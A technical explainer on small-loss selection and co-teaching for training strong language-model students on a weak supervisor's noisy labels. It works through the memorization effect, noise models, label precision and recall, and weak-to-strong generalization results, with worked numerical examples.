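# Small-loss selection and co-teaching for strong models trained on weak labels

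## Weak labels, strong students and the use of loss to judge a label

Small-loss selection is a way to train a classifier on data in which some labels are wrong. The method computes a loss for each training example, which is high when the model's prediction disagrees with the label, and updates the model only on the examples with a low loss. Researchers first developed it largely on image datasets whose labels they had corrupted on purpose. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018), a well-known version, trains two networks that pick low-loss examples for each other.

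The same difficulty arises when a capable language model learns from labels that a less capable model produced. Some of those labels are wrong, and nobody has marked which ones. The loss is an attractive signal for finding them because training already computes it, so using it requires no extra labels or human time.

### The weak-to-strong setup

People may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves, a problem that is hard to study directly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, introduced the setup as a stand-in for this problem, with a small model in place of the person. The procedure has three steps.

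1. **Train the weak supervisor.** Split a labelled dataset in half and fine-tune a small pretrained model on the first half, using the true labels.
2. **Label the held-out data.** Run the weak supervisor on the second half, which it has never seen. Its predictions are the weak labels. Some are right and some are wrong.
3. **Train the strong student.** Fine-tune a larger pretrained model on the second half, using the weak labels in place of the true ones.

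Two details matter for replication. Burns and colleagues kept related examples, such as those that share a question or a premise, in the same half, so that the supervisor could not label text it had partly seen in training. In their language tasks, they also used soft labels, which are the supervisor's class probabilities (for example, 0.7 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no"), rather than hard labels, which keep only the more likely class.

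The student can outperform its supervisor because it already learned a good deal about the task in pretraining. On this view, the weak labels only have to show the student which task to do, and they may do that even if many of them are wrong.

The usual score for the result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. It requires one more training run, in which a copy of the strong model learns from the true labels and so sets a ceiling:

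PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling score − supervisor's score)

Suppose the weak supervisor reaches 60% accuracy, the student trained on its labels reaches 72%, and the same strong model trained on true labels reaches 80%, which is the ceiling. The student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so its PGR is 0.6. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, 1 if it matches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor. PGR becomes unstable when the gap is narrow. One point of student accuracy changes it by 0.05 in this example, but would change it by 0.25 if the ceiling were only four points above the supervisor.

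In experiments by Burns and colleagues with models from the GPT-4 family, plain fine-tuning on weak labels often recovered more than half the gap for the largest students on language tasks, but usually only about a tenth of it on predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Those models are now old, but researchers still use the setup. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues paired a supervisor of half a billion parameters (Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat) with a student of four billion (Qwen3-4B-Base). On chat preferences, two researchers who spent seven days tuning earlier methods reached a PGR of 0.23, and a team of AI agents then reached 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding, and a trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, showed no statistically significant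 gain. A high PGR for one pair of models on one dataset is therefore weak evidence about another pair.

### What the loss on one example measures

A classifier assigns a probability to every class. The standard loss for training it is cross-entropy, which Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, write for a single example as minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the observed label:

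loss = −ln p(observed label)

A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

If the student assigns a film review a probability of 0.95 for "positive" and 0.05 for "negative", the loss is 0.05 when the weak label is "positive" and 3.00 when it is "negative". The loss depends only on the student's prediction and the weak label, not on the review's true sentiment. If the review is sarcastic and actually negative, a supervisor that misses the sarcasm produces a wrong label with a loss of 0.05, while one that catches it produces a correct label with a loss of 3.00. A rule that keeps low-loss labels would then keep the wrong label and discard the correct one.

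A low loss means that the student agrees with the label. This agreement is evidence that the label is correct only where the student tends to be right on the examples that the supervisor gets wrong.

Ranking examples by soft-label loss partly ranks them by how confident the supervisor was. Cross-entropy against a soft label averages the loss over the classes, weighted by the supervisor's probabilities, and it is lowest when the student reproduces those probabilities exactly. That minimum is 0.61 for a label of 0.7 and 0.3, but 0.06 for a label of 0.99 and 0.01. Anyone who wants to measure only the student's disagreement should compute the loss against the hard label, even if training uses the soft one.

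### Selecting by loss, and scoring the selection

Small-loss selection begins with a warm-up, in which the model trains on all the examples. At each later update, the method ranks examples by their current loss, keeps the share with the lowest loss, and updates the model on those alone. The share kept at epoch T (the T-th pass through the data) is called the keep rate, R(T). The method relies on the memorization effect, the observation that networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones. According to Han and colleagues, the classifier must already be reliable enough for its small-loss examples to be the correctly labelled ones.

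Label precision and label recall measure how good a selection is. Label precision is the share of selected examples whose label is correct. Label recall is the share of all correctly labelled examples that the selection keeps. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), gives formulas for both.

The following example shows how the result of selection depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. A supervisor labels 700 of 1,000 two-class examples correctly, and a student would classify 800 of them correctly. We keep every example on which the student's prediction matches the weak label, which is a crude version of keeping examples with low loss. In the first row below, the student's errors are independent of the supervisor's. In the second, the supervisor also mislabeled every example that the student gets wrong.

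| Student's errors | Correct labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Label precision | Label recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the supervisor's | 560 of 700 | 60 of 300 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| All shared with the supervisor | 700 of 700 | 200 of 300 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Each model's accuracy is the same in both rows. The selection removes 240 of the 300 wrong labels when errors are independent, but only 100 when they are shared. Perfect recall in the second row is not reassuring, because the student predicts the same wrong labels that remain, so their loss cannot be used to identify them.

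Recall equals precision times the keep rate, divided by the share of all labels that are correct. Random selection is the natural baseline. If 70% of the labels are correct, its precision would be about 0.70, the same as using all the data, and its recall would equal the keep rate. The keep rate also limits what any method can achieve. With the same labels, a selection that keeps 80% of the examples cannot have precision above 0.875, however good the ranking is. Both measures require true labels for at least a sample of the data.

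### Kinds of label error

Most researchers who study wrong labels have created the errors artificially, to control how many there are and where they occur. They usually do this with a transition matrix, whose rows are the true classes and whose columns are the assigned labels. Each entry is the probability that an example of the row's class gets the column's label, so every row adds up to 1.

Two patterns are common. In symmetric flipping, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. In pair flipping, the errors in each class all go to one other class, which imitates a labeller who confuses two similar categories. With three classes and 30% of the labels wrong, the matrices are:

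| True class | Symmetric: A | Symmetric: B | Symmetric: C | Pair: A | Pair: B | Pair: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |

Both types of noise have the same error rate, but pair flipping leaves the correct label with a smaller lead over the most common wrong label. The difference is larger with the five classes that Han and colleagues used. With half the labels flipped symmetrically, the correct label leads each wrong one by 37.5 percentage points. With 45% of the labels flipped in pairs, the lead is 10 points.

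This difference also appears with pretrained language models. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a text classifier of about 395 million parameters on 2,818 examples and corrupted a fifth of the labels. Symmetric flips lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while flips to the option that the model already tended to confuse with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. These are single runs, and they chose the confusable options by looking at the test items, which may exaggerate the gap. They did not try flips to a fixed but unrelated option, so the larger drop could come from the errors concentrating on one label, from the similarity between the two options, or from both.

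Symmetric and pair flipping are both class-conditional noise, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on the example's true class. This assumption makes the problem much easier, because with enough data the errors can average out. Gui and colleagues prove that, with such noise, a network that minimises its expected cross-entropy on the noisy labels still predicts the true class for every input, provided that examples of each class are more likely to receive the correct label than any other single label.

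Instance-dependent errors do not average out in this way. The probability of a wrong label depends on the particular input, so a blurred photograph or a sarcastic review is more likely to be mislabeled than a straightforward example of the same class. Because the risk can vary widely within a class, no single transition matrix fully describes these errors.

Burns and colleagues note that a weak model's mistakes are instance-dependent, which makes them much harder to deal with than uniform noise. A weak supervisor makes the same prediction whenever it is given the same input, and it tends to be wrong repeatedly on the kinds of input it misjudges, so more data of those kinds only repeats the error. Burns and colleagues also point out that a student which fitted unlimited weak labels perfectly would reproduce its supervisor and have a PGR of zero.

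Before the weak-to-strong work, Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021) used nearly the same procedure to generate realistic label errors in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*. They trained "rater" models on one part of a clean dataset and had them label the rest. To test realism, they compared these labels with human labels for 10,000 small photographs, after adjusting the human error rate to match. On a scale where 0 means identical label distributions, the model-made labels were 0.301 away from the human ones at a medium error rate, compared with 0.320 for class-conditional flips and 0.335 for symmetric flips. The order was the same at low and high error rates, though the differences are modest. At equal error rates, the model-made errors tended to be harder to train on than random flips in tasks with two classes and easier in tasks with more.

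That exception matters less than it might seem, because much weak-to-strong research uses two-class tasks. Burns and colleagues converted all 22 of their language datasets to two-class tasks, and all three of Wen and colleagues' test problems have two classes. With two classes, a wrong label can only be the other class, so symmetric and pair flipping are the same. The remaining question is which examples are mislabeled.

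Labels from large language models have some of the same structure. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3-70b to label a dataset of semantic relations, and about half the labels were wrong. The share of correct labels varied widely from class to class, whereas artificial noise at a similar rate spread errors evenly. The mistakes also followed real relationships between the classes, and three different language models made similar ones. This last finding is a concern for selection by loss, because if language models tend to confuse the same things, a strong student may start out sharing some of its supervisor's mistakes, as in the second row of the worked case above.

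A wrong weak label is an imitable error if it follows a pattern that the student can easily learn or already shares. Such a label can have a low loss from the start. A wrong label that clashes with what the student learned in pretraining should have a high loss, so loss-based selection has a fair chance of catching it. The proportion of a weak supervisor's errors that are of each kind has to be measured, and it may differ between tasks and between pairs of supervisor and student.

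*Trust Functions* (2026) notes that when weak-to-strong training is treated as a data selection problem, the main difficulty is identifying which weak labels are correct. Small-loss selection tries to identify them from the student's loss early in training. Does that loss distinguish correct weak labels from incorrect ones?

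## When networks fit correct labels before wrong ones

If a network fits correct labels first, as the memorization effect implies, wrong labels will have higher losses than correct ones for part of training. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers trained from scratch on noisy data. A pretrained student has already learned a lot before it sees the weak labels, but the experiments from scratch show what the effect depends on and when it fails.

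### Networks can eventually fit any labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label in a training set with a random one and trained standard networks on the result. Their main dataset was CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes such as "cat", "ship" and "truck". A random label carries no information about its photograph, so a network can fit it only by memorizing it.

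The networks fit nearly all of the random labels. A small version of the Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on test images, about what guessing would give. The same network trained on the true labels also reached 100% in training, but 85.75% on test images. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, a network fit 95.20% of about a million random labels across 1,000 categories. Zhang and colleagues did not retune any training settings for the random labels, and training slowed by only a small constant factor.

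They also corrupted only some of the labels. The networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while test error climbed towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that deep networks can still generalize, but their capacity alone does not explain why they do.

Small-loss selection has to use losses from before the end of a long training run. By the end, the network has fitted correct and wrong labels alike, so all the losses are close to zero and no longer help tell the two apart.

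### Evidence that correct labels come first

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) studied the earlier stages of training. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, after replacing either the labels with random ones or the images with random noise.

Arpit and colleagues trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points and counted how often it misclassified each example. With real data, many examples were almost always right or almost always wrong, so some are easy and others hard whatever the starting weights. With random images, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. They concluded that networks first learn patterns that many examples share, which are present in real data but not in noise.

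The hard examples in this experiment had correct labels, but the networks got them wrong after one epoch. A high loss early in training can therefore come from either a wrong label or a correct label on an unusual image. Selection that starts early will tend to discard both kinds of example, which lowers label recall.

Arpit and colleagues also replaced between 20% and 80% of the training data with noise and tracked accuracy through training. With random labels, validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy became high, and then fell. The networks had learned most of what was useful before they fitted the noise. Over the same period, the share of validation images whose predicted class changed after a tiny alteration rose sharply, a sign that fitting the noise required a more complicated boundary between classes.

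This evidence is indirect, because validation accuracy does not show what happens to each wrongly labelled example. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, tracked those examples separately. They flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random and trained a ResNet-34, a common image network, on the result. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the wrongly labelled images. Later it switched to predicting the wrong labels. Before the switch, the wrong labels on these images have a high loss because the network predicts the true class instead.

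### Why correctly labelled examples dominate early training

Liu and colleagues use the gradient, which determines how each update changes the weights, to explain why networks fit correct labels first. With cross-entropy, each example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. Examples whose labels the network gives low probability therefore contribute a lot, while those it already fits contribute almost nothing.

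Suppose a two-class problem includes 100 images of one class, all sharing a feature that identifies it, and 20 of them, chosen at random, have the wrong label. Each of the 80 correct labels pushes the network to rely on that feature more, and each wrong label pushes it to rely on the feature less. The size of each push is the gap between the label and the prediction.

| Probability given to the true class | Total push from 80 correct labels | Total push from 20 wrong labels |
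|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (start of training) | 40 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 24 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 18 |

At the start of training, every example's gradient is the same size, so the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones because there are more of them, and the network learns the true class. As it improves, the gradients from correct labels shrink and those from wrong labels grow. They cancel when the network gives the true class a probability of 0.8, the share of labels that are correct. The loss is then 0.22 on a correct label and 1.61 on a wrong one, so selection by loss would work well.

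Training continues past the balance point because images also have features of their own. A wrongly labelled photograph may have an odd background or an unusual patch of colour, and the network can use that detail to fit the wrong label without changing its predictions for other images. At the balance point, each wrong label still produces a gradient four times as large as each correct one (0.8 against 0.2). Nothing cancels that gradient in the features unique to an image, so the network memorizes the wrong label.

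Liu and colleagues proved that the memorization effect can occur without a deep network. They studied a linear classifier trained on two clusters of points, in a space with somewhat fewer dimensions than there are examples, with a random share of the labels replaced by coin flips. If the clusters are tight enough, gradient descent first gets better at predicting the true classes of the wrongly labelled points. Correct labels then contribute less to the gradient and wrong labels contribute more, until the classifier memorizes every wrong label.

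Networks fit correct labels first only if those labels are in the majority and the wrong ones have no pattern of their own. Random errors have no pattern, so their gradients only weakly oppose the majority's along any shared feature. If the wrong labels were concentrated on images with a common feature, as a weak supervisor's may be, their gradients along that feature would add up too, and the network could learn the error as early as it learns the class.

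The same analysis led Liu and colleagues to a method that does not discard any examples. Early-learning regularization adds a term to the loss:

total loss = cross-entropy + λ × average of ln(1 − ⟨p, t⟩)

Here p is the network's current vector of class probabilities for an example, t is a target vector computed from its earlier outputs for the same example, ⟨p, t⟩ is the sum of their class-by-class products, and λ sets the strength of the added term. The term is lowest when the current prediction agrees with the earlier ones. If the network used to predict "dog" for a photograph labelled "cat", the term pushes towards "dog" and offsets the push from the wrong label. On correctly labelled examples, it maintains a push towards the correct label that would otherwise fade. Like selection, the method relies on the memorization effect, because the targets only help if the early outputs were right.

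### Losses in a network that has learned the noise

The gradient account describes how the network changes during training. Gui and colleagues instead analysed the point at which the network has learned how often each class receives each label but has not memorized individual examples. This extends the balance point in the calculation above to any number of classes.

The theorem assumes class-conditional noise. Under such noise, the network with the lowest expected cross-entropy outputs row A of the transition matrix for an image of class A, rather than giving one label a probability of 1. If 55% of A images are labeled A and 45% are labeled B, it gives every A image a probability of 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B.

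The matrix determines the loss on any example. Suppose two images are labeled B, but one is really a B and the other is an A. The loss on each is minus the logarithm of the probability that an image of its true class receives the label B. The correctly labeled image therefore has the lower loss whenever a B image is more likely than an A image to be labeled B.

Gui and colleagues call the matrix diagonally dominant if each diagonal entry is larger than every other entry in its row and column. According to the theorem, if the matrix is diagonally dominant, every correctly labelled example has a lower loss than every wrongly labelled example with the same observed label. The result does not cover examples with different observed labels, so they rank examples class by class.

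No real network reaches this ideal exactly, but they also showed that the ordering still holds as long as every predicted probability is off by less than half the difference between the two matrix entries. The table shows both results for three kinds of noise.

| Noise | Probability of the observed label: correct | Probability of the observed label: wrong | Loss: correct | Loss: wrong | Error tolerated |
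|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 50%, ten classes | 0.50 | 0.056 | 0.69 | 2.89 | 0.22 |
| Pair flipping, 45% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Pair flipping, 55% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.60 | None: order reversed |

With symmetric noise, the losses on correct and wrong labels are 2.2 apart, so even a crude ranking would separate most examples. With 45% pair flipping they are only 0.2 apart, although fewer of the labels are wrong. Suppose the network's probability for the observed label is 0.06 too low on a correct example and 0.06 too high on a wrong one. Under pair flipping, the losses become 0.71 for the correct label and 0.67 for the wrong one, so small-loss selection would rank the wrong label first. Under symmetric noise, the same errors give 0.82 and 2.16, so the correct label still has the lower loss.

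A narrow gap makes selection harder in two ways. First, losses on easy and hard images can easily differ by more than 0.2, so the losses for correct and wrong labels overlap and the ranking mixes them. Second, a loss threshold chosen on one kind of noise may be useless on another. A threshold of 1.0 would separate correct labels from wrong ones perfectly in the symmetric row of the table, but would keep every example in both pair-flipping rows.

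Experiments by Gui and colleagues on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this account. The distribution of losses had two clear peaks under symmetric noise, but the peaks were much less distinct under pair flipping. Once pair flipping reached 50%, many wrong labels had lower losses than correct ones, as expected from the theorem.

They also ranked examples by their average loss over training and measured label precision in the selected set. With about 45% of the labels wrong in a symmetric pattern, 94.7% of the selected labels were correct. With 40% wrong through pair flipping, 84.7% were correct, even though that dataset had fewer wrong labels. The error rate alone is thus a poor guide to how well selection will work.

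When Gui and colleagues trained on a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the noisy set, the larger sets gave higher precision and a wider gap between the losses on correct and wrong labels. The theorem also implies this, since a network trained on more examples should come closer to the true label frequencies.

The theorem does not establish when in training a network comes closest to those frequencies, or that it stays there. With a finite dataset and enough capacity, the network goes on to memorize the training labels.

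### How long the difference lasts

Selection has to happen after the network has learned something and before it has memorized much. How long that period lasts depends on the network and how it is trained.

What a network has already learned strongly affects how quickly it fits a wrong label. Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, trained two networks of the same type, one on correct CIFAR-10 labels and the other on labels with 50% noise. They then trained each on a single photograph of a deer labelled "cat". The first network, which had a test accuracy of 95%, took 99 steps to fit the wrong label. The second, with a test accuracy of 58%, took two. This result comes from one photograph, but a theoretical analysis of a small network supports it. Together they suggest that memorizing wrong labels makes a network quicker to memorize more of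 them, and that a warm-up which runs too long has this effect.

Forouzesh and colleagues turned this into a measure that requires no true labels. At intervals during training, they give a small batch of examples random labels, train a copy of the network on it for one step, and record how far the loss on that batch falls. A large fall means that the network readily fits arbitrary labels. Across networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, the running average of this measure correlated at 0.88 with accuracy on the wrong training labels, which directly measures memorization. The measure cannot identify which labels are wrong, but it could help someone decide when a warm-up has gone on too long.

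Some training choices slow memorization. Arpit and colleagues compared several regularizers, which are techniques that discourage overfitting, and found dropout the most effective. Dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step, made random labels harder to fit without reducing accuracy on real validation data. But regularizers did not prevent memorization in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, where a regularized network still fitted about 90% of the random ImageNet labels.

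The architecture and the optimizer also affect how distinct the phases of training are. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, compared a network's internal representations at many points during training and identified three phases: general learning, memorization of wrong or unusual examples, and a later phase in which the network already fits everything. The phases were more distinct with plain stochastic gradient descent than with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, and more distinct in a vision transformer than in a ResNet. Large language models are usually transformers trained with a relative of Adam, so the architecture finding suggests more distinct phases for them, while the optimizer finding suggests less distinct ones. Sharon and Dar did not measure the losses of individual examples, and more distinct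 phases may not improve selection.

### Mistakes made by people

All the label errors so far were random by design. According to *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2019), controlled research until then had used only synthetic errors because there were no suitable datasets with real ones. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) created such a dataset from CIFAR-10 by paying 747 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the 50,000 training images. Each image received three labels.

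The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, comes in several versions. Taking the majority vote of the three people who labeled each image leaves 9% of the labels wrong, and using one person's label leaves about 18% wrong. A deliberately difficult version uses a wrong label wherever any of the three gave one, which makes 40% of the labels wrong.

Wei and colleagues first checked whether these errors depend on the image or only on its class. They divided the images of each class into five groups of similar appearance and compared the error patterns. The patterns differed between groups far more than they would under class-conditional noise, with a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶. For example, people mislabeled particular kinds of deer photograph rather than deer photographs at random.

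Wei and colleagues then built a synthetic dataset with the same transition matrix as the human labels, so the two datasets had the same error rate and the same confusions between classes, and differed only in which images were mislabeled. A ResNet-34 memorized the human errors more easily than the synthetic ones. They attribute this to people making mistakes on misleading or ambiguous images, where the wrong label is also easier for a network to fit.

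The difference also affected accuracy. On the version with 40% errors, test accuracy under ordinary training was 9.0 points lower with human labels than with synthetic ones. The gap was 2.6 points for Co-teaching+, a later variant of co-teaching, and 2.4 points for JoCoR, another method that trains two networks on low-loss examples. Early-learning regularization did 1.6 points better on the human labels. But on CIFAR-100N, a companion dataset with 100 classes and also 40% errors, the gap for ordinary training was only 1.2 points, and both two-network methods did slightly better on human labels.

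These results show that the network's tendency to fit correct labels before wrong ones is weaker when errors fall on ambiguous images, but they do not show that it fitted wrong human labels first.

An example with two classes shows why. Suppose 80% of car photographs are clear, and 5% of those are labeled "truck". The other 20% are ambiguous, and 60% of those are labeled "truck". Truck photographs follow the same pattern, with "car" as the wrong label. Then 84% of all labels are correct, and the matrix is diagonally dominant by a wide margin.

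Now take a network that has learned how often each kind of photograph receives each label. Among photographs with the label "truck", the losses are:

| Photograph | Label | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clear truck | Correct | 0.05 |
| Ambiguous car | Wrong | 0.51 |
| Ambiguous truck | Correct | 0.92 |
| Clear car | Wrong | 3.00 |

Selection by loss would work well on the clear photographs, but among the ambiguous ones it would keep the wrong labels and drop the correct ones. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that every image of a class has the same chance of a wrong label. A user who checked only the average matrix would miss the problem.

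### A task in which wrong labels come first

Liu and Lu (May 2026) found the reverse order in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*. They trained small networks on arithmetic modulo 113, where 100 + 20 = 7 because the count starts again after 113. The training set contained half of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and Liu and Lu replaced some of its answers with random wrong ones.

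In the first epochs, accuracy on the wrong labels rose sooner than accuracy on the correct ones. This happened with four optimizers, both in networks large enough to memorize everything and in smaller ones. The difference in speed was modest, but larger when fewer labels were wrong.

Liu and Lu explain this by comparing how much each update helps the average example in each group. They used full-batch training, which computes every update from the whole training set. At the start, the correctly and wrongly labeled examples pulled the weights in partly conflicting directions, but each update still reduced the loss on both groups. They argue that each wrongly labeled example could receive a larger share of the benefit because its group was smaller. But a smaller group also contributes less to the update, so the explanation depends on the particular gradients in these networks as well as on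 group size.

The nature of the task probably matters too. Photographs of trucks resemble each other, so a network can apply what it learns from one truck to the next. In this arithmetic task, the numbers are arbitrary symbols to the network, and nothing visible connects 100 + 20 with 3 + 4, although the answer to both is 7 in this task. Liu and Lu found that the networks quickly fitted all the training answers, but that test accuracy improved substantially only much later. So the networks were not yet making much use of the underlying rule when they fitted the correct labels. Without a shared pattern to learn from, correct labels lose the advantage they have in Liu and colleagues' account. This alone does not explain why the networks fitted the wrong labels before the correct ones.

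Liu and Lu report a similar order on MNIST, again with full-batch training. With 5% of the labels wrong, the network matched 2.86% of the correct labels and 10.87% of the wrong ones after the first epoch. By the second epoch, it matched 46.29% of the correct labels and 6.47% of the wrong ones. The numbers were almost the same with 20% of the labels wrong.

This second result, on MNIST, is not good evidence that the network fitted wrong labels first, because guessing alone would produce it. After one epoch, which in full-batch training is a single update, the network predicted the true digit for under 3% of the images, which is worse than chance, and one of the nine other digits for the remaining 97%. If the wrong labels were spread evenly over those nine digits, the network would match about 97 ÷ 9 = 10.8% of them by chance, which is almost exactly what Liu and Lu observed. The same objection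 doesn't apply to the arithmetic result, because a random guess there is right less than 1% of the time and accuracy on the wrong labels went far above that.

Each update in the arithmetic experiments used the full dataset, whereas image classifiers normally train on small batches. Liu and Lu expect small batches to weaken or remove the reversal, because an update that helps fit the wrong labels in one batch does little to fit those in the next. But full-batch training cannot fully explain the reversal, because the proof by Liu and colleagues also uses every example in each update, and there the network fits the correct labels first. In that proof, the two classes differ along a single direction, which the network can find immediately, while the rule for modular addition takes a long time to learn.

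Small-loss selection therefore depends as much on how long the network takes to learn the pattern behind the correct labels as on the share of labels that are wrong. If validation accuracy is still near chance at the end of the warm-up, a low loss mostly reflects which examples the network memorized first, and in the arithmetic task those were more often mislabeled.

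## Whether a strong student's early loss exposes a weak model's errors

Pretraining should make a strong student slower to fit wrong labels than a network trained from scratch, which would keep its early loss on those labels high. But the weak supervisor's errors follow patterns, so the student should learn them faster than random errors, and that would lower the loss.

### Why the loss might miss a supervisor's errors

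Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that a weak supervisor labels inputs deterministically, so the chance of an error on any one input is either 0 or 1. This rules out class-conditional noise, which the diagonal-dominance theorem assumes, and they doubt that the usual models of instance-dependent noise fit either.

If a supervisor mislabels every sarcastic review, the student sees no correctly labeled sarcastic reviews that could outweigh the errors. A student that perfectly fitted unlimited labels of this kind would copy its supervisor. Its loss on hard labels would then be zero everywhere, so the loss could not separate correct labels from wrong ones.

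A student can also copy its supervisor from limited data. Lang and colleagues describe a rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and leaves all other reviews unlabelled. A student that only counts words can fit every label, including the rule's mistakes, by giving "incredible" a large positive weight, "horrible" a large negative weight, and every other word a weight of zero. A simple classifier trained on the same labels, but using the output of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns sentences into vectors, does better than the rule. The difference comes from how the student represents the text.

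### Why the loss might reveal them

A real student trains on a limited number of examples and has to treat some of them as similar. Its loss on a wrong label then depends on which examples it groups together.

Suppose a training set includes 1,100 negative reviews, of which 1,000 are straightforward and 100 are sarcastic. The supervisor labels all the straightforward ones correctly but labels 90 of the sarcastic ones "positive". The table shows the losses on the sarcastic reviews for two students that have each learned how often the reviews in a group receive each label.

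| How the student groups reviews | Probability of "negative" for a sarcastic review | Loss on the 90 wrong labels | Loss on the 10 correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All negative reviews together | 0.92 | 2.50 | 0.09 |
| Sarcastic reviews separately | 0.10 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

Small-loss selection would discard the wrong labels with the first student and keep them with the second. The same pretrained model can become either student, because it can use its understanding of sarcasm to recognize a negative review or to predict the supervisor's mistake. Recognizing negative reviews has an advantage early in training because 1,010 labels support predicting "negative" for them and only 90 support an exception for sarcasm. A model may therefore behave like the first student early in training and become like the second by the end.

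Lang and colleagues define the favourable case through a property called expansion. Each input has a neighbourhood, such as its fluent paraphrases or the inputs close to it in some representation. Take any sufficiently large set U of wrongly labelled inputs, and let N(U) be all the inputs in their neighbourhoods. Expansion requires that, for some constant c:

share of correctly labelled inputs that lie in N(U) > c × share of wrongly labelled inputs that lie in U

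If the student usually makes the same prediction for neighbouring inputs, it cannot fit the wrong labels in U without misclassifying many correctly labelled inputs. Those wrong labels should therefore keep a high loss. This last step is an inference, because the proofs concern the student's overall error rate, not its loss on single examples.

Some evidence suggests that students do encode the right answers. Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on their models' internal activations, using true labels, and averaged the results over several language tasks. The classifiers reached 72% accuracy on the original pretrained models and 78% on models already fine-tuned on weak labels, so training on partly wrong labels had made the true answer easier to extract. Full fine-tuning on true labels reached 82%.

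Students might succeed only because they saw similar questions and answers in pretraining. To test this, Burns and colleagues used image models pretrained without labels as students. The supervisor, an old network called AlexNet, classified 56.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly. A linear classifier trained on AlexNet's labels, using the features of one student, a vision transformer, reached 64.2%, a PGR of 0.42.

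### How label precision depends on the wrong labels kept

Let p be the accuracy of the weak labels, a the chance that a correct label falls in the small-loss set, and b the chance that a wrong label does. Of all the examples, a share pa is correct and selected, and a share (1 − p)b is wrong and selected. Label precision is the correct share divided by the sum of the two:

label precision = pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b)

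The denominator is the keep rate, and a is the label recall. With p = 0.7 and a = 0.9, the results are:

| Chance of keeping a wrong label (b) | Keep rate | Label precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 95% |
| 0.6 | 0.81 | 78% |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 70% |

Selection multiplies the odds that a label is correct by a ÷ b. In the first row, it turns odds of 7 to 3 into 21 to 1. In the last row, selection keeps correct and wrong labels at the same rate, so precision doesn't change. If b were higher than a, selection would lower precision.

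Recall is 0.9 in all three rows, so the difference comes entirely from b, which is low only if the student has not yet learned the supervisor's errors when examples are selected.

### Accuracy that peaks within the first epoch

Burns and colleagues tracked their students' accuracy on true labels during training. When the student was only slightly stronger than its supervisor, accuracy typically rose throughout. When the gap was larger, accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch.

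This differs from the memorization that image networks show over many epochs. In the first epoch, the student sees each example only once, so it cannot memorize labels through repetition. The fall in test accuracy suggests that the student is learning a general pattern in its supervisor's errors. If so, its loss also falls on wrong labels it has not yet trained on, so scoring only unseen examples would not avoid the problem.

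To measure how much the students lost, Burns and colleagues used true labels to find the best stopping point. Stopping there raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling, the task of predicting which chatbot reply people prefer. On language tasks, it raised PGR by 15 points compared with the end of training, and by 10 points compared with stopping according to held-out weak labels. Stopping according to weak labels therefore achieved only about a third of the possible gain on language tasks, presumably because a student scores better on those labels when it copies its supervisor's errors. The accuracies at the best stopping point may be slightly too high because the evaluations were noisy.

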